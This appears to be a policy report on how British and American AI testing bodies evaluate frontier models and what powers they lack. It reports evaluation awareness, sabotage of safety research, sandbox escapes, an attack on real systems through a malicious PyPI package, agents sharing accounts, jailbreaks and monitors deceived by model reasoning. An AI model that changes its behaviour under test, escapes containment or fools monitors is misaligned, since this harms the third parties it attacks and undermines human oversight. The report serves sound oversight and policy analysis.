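Cheating mostly affects tests of ability, but tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this recognition while testing whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. The models played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. The testers found no sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

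Those figures come from tests that AISI had already made more realistic by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To check the imitation, the testers showed models pairs of records, one from a test and one from AISI staff's real use of the product, and asked which was the test. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the sabotage tasks, the models could still tell the difference. This may be unavoidable, because people rarely give a model such tasks in ordinary use, so the task itself is a clue. Souly and colleagues point out that if people did start giving models the same tasks in real work, the models would be just as likely to suspect a test, and the test would still be a fair guide to how they behave.

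AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that test awareness was declining.

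Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more dangerous requests. Other researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. Frontier models learn from web text that includes many articles about AI testing, and if the same thing happens to them, nobody could detect it by reading their reasoning.

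AI systems may also recognise government testers fairly easily. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where the agent was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

### From a score to harm in use

A capable model leads to harm only if somebody wants to cause it, gets past the safeguards and finds a weak target, and an evaluation gives little indication of how often that will happen. Even for something as harmless as customer service, scores predict behavior poorly. Kirgis and colleagues looked at tasks in which a simulated customer keeps pushing for an improper refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same reliability score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

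The most direct evidence that tests can miss dangerous behaviour comes from Anthropic. Its models attacked real organisations during cyber tests in 2026, and the company wrote in September that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even these figures are hard to apply to real situations, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

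### Results that expire

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the tools it had. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and they scored differently despite sharing a name. Behaviour can also change between models. AISI found no sabotage of safety research by the early version of Opus 4.5, but it found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise such work, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. AISI also says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, so officials can't assume that a new model can do everything the old one could.

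An agent's score also depends on its tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding a missing tool often raised the score by more than 10%. A developer can add a tool months after release without changing the model.

AI capabilities also advance while officials deliberate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that two models then beat that trend, and that AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster one. A sensible certificate would name the model version, the tools and the token limit, and would lapse when any of them changed.

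### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and it never does. If the true chance of failure on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system passes all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate at which a clean record would occur one time in twenty. When *n* is large, this limit is about 3 divided by *n*, so 300 clean trials are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials.

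| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate would be terrible for a product with millions of users. The first row applies to the previous section's results, since Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts. On that evidence alone, its real success rate could have been as high as one in four. Long tests are too expensive to repeat 30,000 times. One attempt by Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 30,000 would cost about $2.5 million, a quarter of the $10 million a year that the Associated Press says CAISI receives.

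The same calculation shows how little AISI's July incident reveals about most of the models involved. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs of AISI's hacking exercise, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that does this in none of nine runs could still have a true rate of up to 28%.

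Those runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Failures also cluster in particular conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which its models broke into real systems. If those failures had been spread evenly, at about 1 in 23,500 runs, a 300-run test would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of catching one. But four of the six came from the same faulty exercise, so whether a tester saw the problem might have depended largely on whether they used that exercise.

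The formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions the model will meet in use. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption because they look for the weakest point, learn from each refusal and change their next attempt. Even if they guessed at random, a safeguard that fails on average once in 10,000 tries would fail at least once in 10,000 automated tries about 63% of the time. The attacker can then reuse and share the prompt that worked, and the safeguard's failure rate for that prompt may be close to 100%. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that produces reusable jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For safeguards, testers are therefore better off reporting how much skill and time a break took than the percentage of prompts refused.

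### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three break-ins, and in September it reported a fourth. AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August.

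Anthropic's cases began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In the worst case, Mythos 5 set out to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It uploaded the package, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

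Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company also said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

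Any state that tests strong models on hacking has to plan for accidental attacks on real systems. A company whose systems a government laboratory attacks may not care that it was an accident, and if the company is in another country, its government may not either. Hiring a contractor doesn't remove the risk, since a contractor supplied Anthropic's exercises. Officials also can't rely on victims to raise the alarm, because neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. AISI noticed its own incident only after the agents had been active for up to three days. It has since searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

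AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Cutting the connection is safer, but it may lower scores and make the test easier for the model to recognise. Some kinds of supervision help. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, while monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

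### Can better methods close the gaps?

Many people who build these tests think most of the problems are fixable. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", raising the token limit until doing so no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading records is affordable even with AI models doing much of the reading, because spotting one kind of behaviour in a record is far easier than carrying out the task. They think even well-designed tasks will need such reading, because agents will keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw.

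These replies are convincing on elicitation and faulty tasks, where more money and care clearly produce better answers. But Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so finding the point where a model stops improving may be expensive. The methods for dealing with cheating seem to work for now, but AISI warns that they may become less effective as models get better at hiding what they do.

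I am aware of no comparable progress on behaviour.

Anthropic's pre-release tests now include the conditions that led to its incidents, but the company expects that other gaps remain. It says that how to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. AISI's realistic set-up worked for ordinary programming but not for the sabotage tasks it was meant for.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures if it has too few trials. Records of real use might provide enough cases to find them. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents, far more than any testing body could produce, although these came from tests and training rather than from customers. Developers hold records like these and governments generally don't, so better evidence on rare failures depends partly on governments getting access to the records.

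### What governments can measure now

Testers can measure these things fairly well:

- whether a model can complete a specific task that a computer can check, such as breaking into a given machine, provided that they allow plenty of tokens and read the record for cheating
- which of two models is better at the same tasks under the same conditions
- whether a known jailbreak works on a particular version of a model

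They can measure these only roughly:

- the longest task a model can manage, which for hacking was two hours or 14 depending on the token limit
- how much a model helps an unskilled person, because studies with volunteers are slow and often small
- how hard a safeguard is to break, since a few hours' work by one expert team is a small sample
- that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is most believable when it also fails much easier tasks with a generous limit

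They can't yet measure these:

- how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, especially in rare situations where a lot is at stake
- whether a safeguard will fail less than once in 10,000 attempts against people who are trying to break it
- how much harm will follow from releasing a model

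## What may these bodies do, and what was announced?

A good test is useful only if officials can get access to the model and act on the result. AISI and CAISI have no legal right to do either. They test models because developers let them. The British and American governments made several AI safety announcements in 2026, some of which sounded as if they granted new powers, but none gave either body these rights.

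### What the law allows

The difference between a testing body and a regulator matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. Each office could then take these steps.

| Office | Demand access to a model | Compel information | Block a release | Fine a company | Publish without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| CAISI | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Office | Yes | Yes | Partly: companies need no prior approval, but it can have a model withdrawn | Yes | Yes, except for trade secrets |

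*The AI Office acts for the European Commission, which makes the formal decisions.*

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models or halt unsafe development. AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. CAISI also depends on voluntary cooperation. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

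Publishing is harder to classify. AISI publishes many results, including ones unwelcome to developers, such as its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI publishes its findings so that others can address the risks, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates. She did not say whether a developer can ask for changes to a report or stop its publication. Even without a formal veto, a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. CAISI's position is clearer, because its own government stopped its reports.

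No statute sets out the duties of either office, so each government can rename, move or redirect its office without asking the legislature. Britain moved AISI to a different department in July 2026, and the United States has renamed CAISI twice. Bills in Congress would write CAISI's role into law, but none has passed.

The voluntary agreements are also easy to change. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bringing the number of participating developers to five. CAISI also said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce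 Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, also relies on a voluntary framework. The law firm Skadden sees it as a continuation of the promises that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023 (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

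### Money and staff

Reports give different figures for CAISI's budget because some count a loan. Congress gives the office about $10 million a year, the figure the Associated Press uses. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the office can plan on, since the loan will run out.

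AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, and the government allocated it £240 million in 2025, according to *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The Associated Press says that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as AISI, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios start from different CAISI totals, and both imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. The gap is likely to grow, since the British government's autumn 2026 Budget included another £120 million for AISI, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK.

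Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that AISI had over a hundred technical experts. Transformer estimated in the summer that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. It also reported that many regarded CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety at the time was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. But a small team can test fewer models for fewer dangers, and it has less time to read the records of what agents did.

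Public money also makes a testing body less dependent on the companies it examines, although Britain has not avoided this dependence entirely. Separately from the new money for AISI, the same Budget created a national AI biosecurity initiative that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This will help researchers do more work, but a British safety programme will also rely on a large gift from two companies whose models it may have to criticise.

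### CAISI in 2026

The White House took closer control of CAISI during 2026, starting with its leadership. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The office has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, is also running it.

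Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried this account from the technology news site The Information in October, along with a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the same two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI.

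In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. The Wall Street Journal reported that this was a pause while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 in July and, with AISI, Kimi K3. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the office as having stopped publishing.

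CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was valuable because it gave outsiders a second set of results to compare with the developer's own. If the halt means the public sees government results only for foreign models, people can't make the same comparison for the American models that most Americans use.

CAISI got a new name in the autumn, but no new powers came with it. Around the same time, on 29 September, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

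In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had begun informally, and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the change could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI's place inside the Commerce Department had not given it much influence. CAISI tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to the model in June, but the results seem to have made little difference to that decision.

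Still, being close to the president helps only if officials want to hear the results. A director who can lose the job in four days and has no legal duty to publish is badly placed to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous. A statute could protect the director and require publication while letting staff brief the White House.

### The September Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists him as representing xAI, but the White House later named his rocket company, SpaceX, as a participant.

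Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure that managers fix any problems. The monitoring covers hacking and biological and chemical threats. One of its aims is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

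None of this assigns CAISI any work. The six signatories also differ from the five developers that have agreed to let CAISI test their models. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but have no testing agreement.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore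 meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

The Accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. It doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves". Sunak had complained in 2023 that AI companies were marking their own homework. Musk described the new arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered an improvement.

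An outside auditor who reports to an independent board committee could find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to mention. American consumer law also forbids deceptive claims, so a company that falsely said it had hired an auditor might face a legal case. But a company that honestly reported weak controls would have broken no rule. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress does so, a signatory can drop any of the commitments.

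Companies can also act without an accord. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back a planned model, Astra 6.1, because it hadn't met the company's safety standards in internal tests. That decision was a good sign, but if OpenAI had disagreed with its testers, no public official could have held the model back.

### Britain's promised law

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised binding rules on AI in the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government intends to introduce in the coming session of Parliament. It said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches how data and AI affect society, welcomed this as confirmation of Labour's election promise and urged ministers to introduce a bill as soon as they could.

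A draft bill was due at the end of 2024 but did not appear. About 20 months after the speech there was still no bill or public consultation, as a parliamentarian with his own AI bill complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. In July 2025 an MP or peer asked the government in writing whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, and did not mention the institute. In November 2025 another minister promised to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultations" but gave no date, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

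The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no dedicated AI bill, and Mondaq called the absence of any substantive AI legislation conspicuous. The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under controlled or relaxed rules).

By then the reason for waiting had changed. Sunak had said that the state didn't yet understand the technology well enough to write laws. Clark, in a 2025 answer, and the minister, replying in the Lords in June 2026, argued instead that each sector's regulators know its risks best. More or better testing by AISI would not address that argument. The British delay is therefore poor evidence that ministers were waiting for the science before legislating. AISI had been testing models for well over two years, and ministers did not name any result that they still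 needed.

The sector argument is reasonable for many uses of AI, because a medicines regulator, for example, knows more than AISI about how a hospital might misuse a diagnostic tool. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't belong to one sector, such as a model that helps criminals break into many kinds of organisation, because no single regulator is responsible for the model.

Pressure for a law increased after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the present to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect child workers that achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with just four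 inspectors. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The example also supports the view that those institutions need legal powers, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors the right to enter factories, and AISI has no equivalent right.

The measures announced that day were cautious. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would consider how rules under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might help identify and report serious AI incidents. It would "explore" strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including AI systems that evade human control. It would also work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Two pilot projects had already used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in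 government systems.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, meaning the operators of essential services. This would leave out developers, who have the records, even though victims often don't know that an AI agent has entered their systems, as the Anthropic incidents showed.

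The Commons committee wanted much more. In November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could:

- require independent checks of developers' safety claims
- pause high-risk training or testing
- delay or prohibit a model's release
- suspend a service whose risks the company can't control

Developers had told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. The committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and that each company decides whether it has met its own. The committee proposed that ministers decide what risks are acceptable, AISI supply technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the rules.

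Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since taken a more active interest, but he has mostly made requests. At the end of November he told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street, but they are free to refuse both.

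### How AISI lost and regained access to American models

Events in September showed how much AISI depends on developers' consent. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although it had previously included the institute in its pre-release testing. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

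Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to protect its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

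A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing embarrassed Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing a leading role for AISI in international AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States, not just Britain's.

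Washington seems to have made a request rather than issued a legal order. This may have made little difference to the companies, because the US government had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June. But it matters to AISI, because a formal order would have had published terms and perhaps a way to challenge it. Without one, AISI could only ask the companies and the White House to change their minds.

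Access resumed in October, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, when the interruption began. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the talks took place at the United Nations General Assembly and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg described the result as a reversal of American policy. When Bloomberg's reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

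A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate. But if American law or pressure forbade them to share the model, they would have to choose between the two governments, and Britain is the smaller market. The law would probably work better against a company that preferred not to cooperate than against one whose own government had told it not to. It would at least have stopped the company from selling the model in Britain before AISI had tested it.

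The episode also makes cooperation between AISI and CAISI look less secure. Cairncross, whose office reportedly asked companies to keep models from AISI, is one of the two White House officials Lutnick invited to help manage CAISI. The two testing bodies have agreed to share research and test models together, and their joint work on Kimi K3 appeared only weeks before the interruption. That model was Chinese, so testing it did not raise American concerns about sharing US technology.

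### Does a testing body need powers?

Some people think AISI gets better information because it cannot punish anyone. Developers give its testers models with the filters off and, according to de Zoete, talk to it every day. A company might be less open with an office that could use the same information to fine it. The minister in the Lords made a similar argument in June when she said that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access".

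AISI has had influence without legal powers. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *英国将加强网络防御*, cites information given to Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led developers to make changes before release. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Commentators cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* think a letter from the institute and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions helped convince Burnham that the risks were urgent.

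The comparison with CAISI suggests that money and political support account for much of this success. Both offices lack powers, but according to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This measure is imperfect because CAISI may have reported problems that the companies kept private, especially from classified tests. Still, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and should be able to find more.

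The argument that companies are more candid with a body that lacks legal powers is harder to test. Nobody can observe how open OpenAI or Anthropic would have been with an AISI that had such powers, and the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August. Companies would also still have reasons to cooperate if AISI gained legal powers, because it finds flaws for them free of charge and a favourable test by a respected public body is good publicity.

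An important weakness of voluntary cooperation is that AISI can only advise a company to delay a launch, even if it judges a model's flaws too dangerous. A member of the House of Lords said in June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked the government to let AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves. She did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before release, so the case doesn't prove that the company acted recklessly.

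A testing body without legal duties can also be slow to answer to Parliament. The Commons committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026, and the request went unconfirmed until September. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. The committee's chair told de Zoete that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been an ordinary scheduling failure at a busy office, but the chair called the request central to gathering evidence for the committee's inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce.

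The committee's proposal for a separate regulator is meant to add enforcement while keeping the benefits of voluntary testing. Companies could continue to work closely with AISI, and the regulator would make the unpopular decisions. The separation would be incomplete, because companies would know that AISI was supplying the regulator with evidence. Parliament could reduce this problem by specifying which findings AISI must pass on, such as a serious danger that a developer refuses to fix, and letting AISI keep the rest confidential.

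## What happened when the United States restricted models without a settled test?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier, and White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back another. None of these models had failed an official test, because the government's own benchmark wasn't due until August. What each side did is fairly clear, but the officials' reasons are much less clear, because most of the explanations come from the companies or anonymous sources.

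### The alarm over Mythos

In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI had shown its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal security staff. Both companies were already working with government agencies to decide who would get access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). So officials were helping to choose who could use the strongest hacking models before there was a published policy for doing so.

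Infighting over how restrictive and compulsory that policy should be delayed it for weeks, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described an unresolved argument inside the administration between those who wanted to free companies to race China, those who wanted to use AI for military advantage, and those who wanted to deal with the worst risks first. The order that Trump signed on 2 June reads like a compromise, since it sets up a government review of the most capable models but states that no one needs permission to release one.

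### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
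2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
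4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for. The 30 days run before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it. A developer whose review dragged on could not sue under the order, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, said that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if officials defined "covered" too narrowly, or if 30 days were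 too short to find the problem.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for people who defend computer systems. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos, so officials had good reason to take reports of a bypass seriously.

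On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

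The department used its export control powers, which are separate from the June order. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the ban reached Anthropic's own employees. When the department ended the restriction, it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So ten days after the president had disclaimed any licensing of new models, his Commerce Department was requiring a licence for two of them. This did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, but a developer who had relied on the order to predict the government's actions would have been badly misled.

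The reported evidence was a single bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

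Anthropic had a lot to gain from this finding, which covers only one report. Officials may have feared that a method that worked on minor flaws would also work on serious ones, or they may have had other evidence. Neither reason appears in the parts of the department's letters that the press has quoted.

The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that joint work had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls entirely but kept the right to bring them back. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look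 for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

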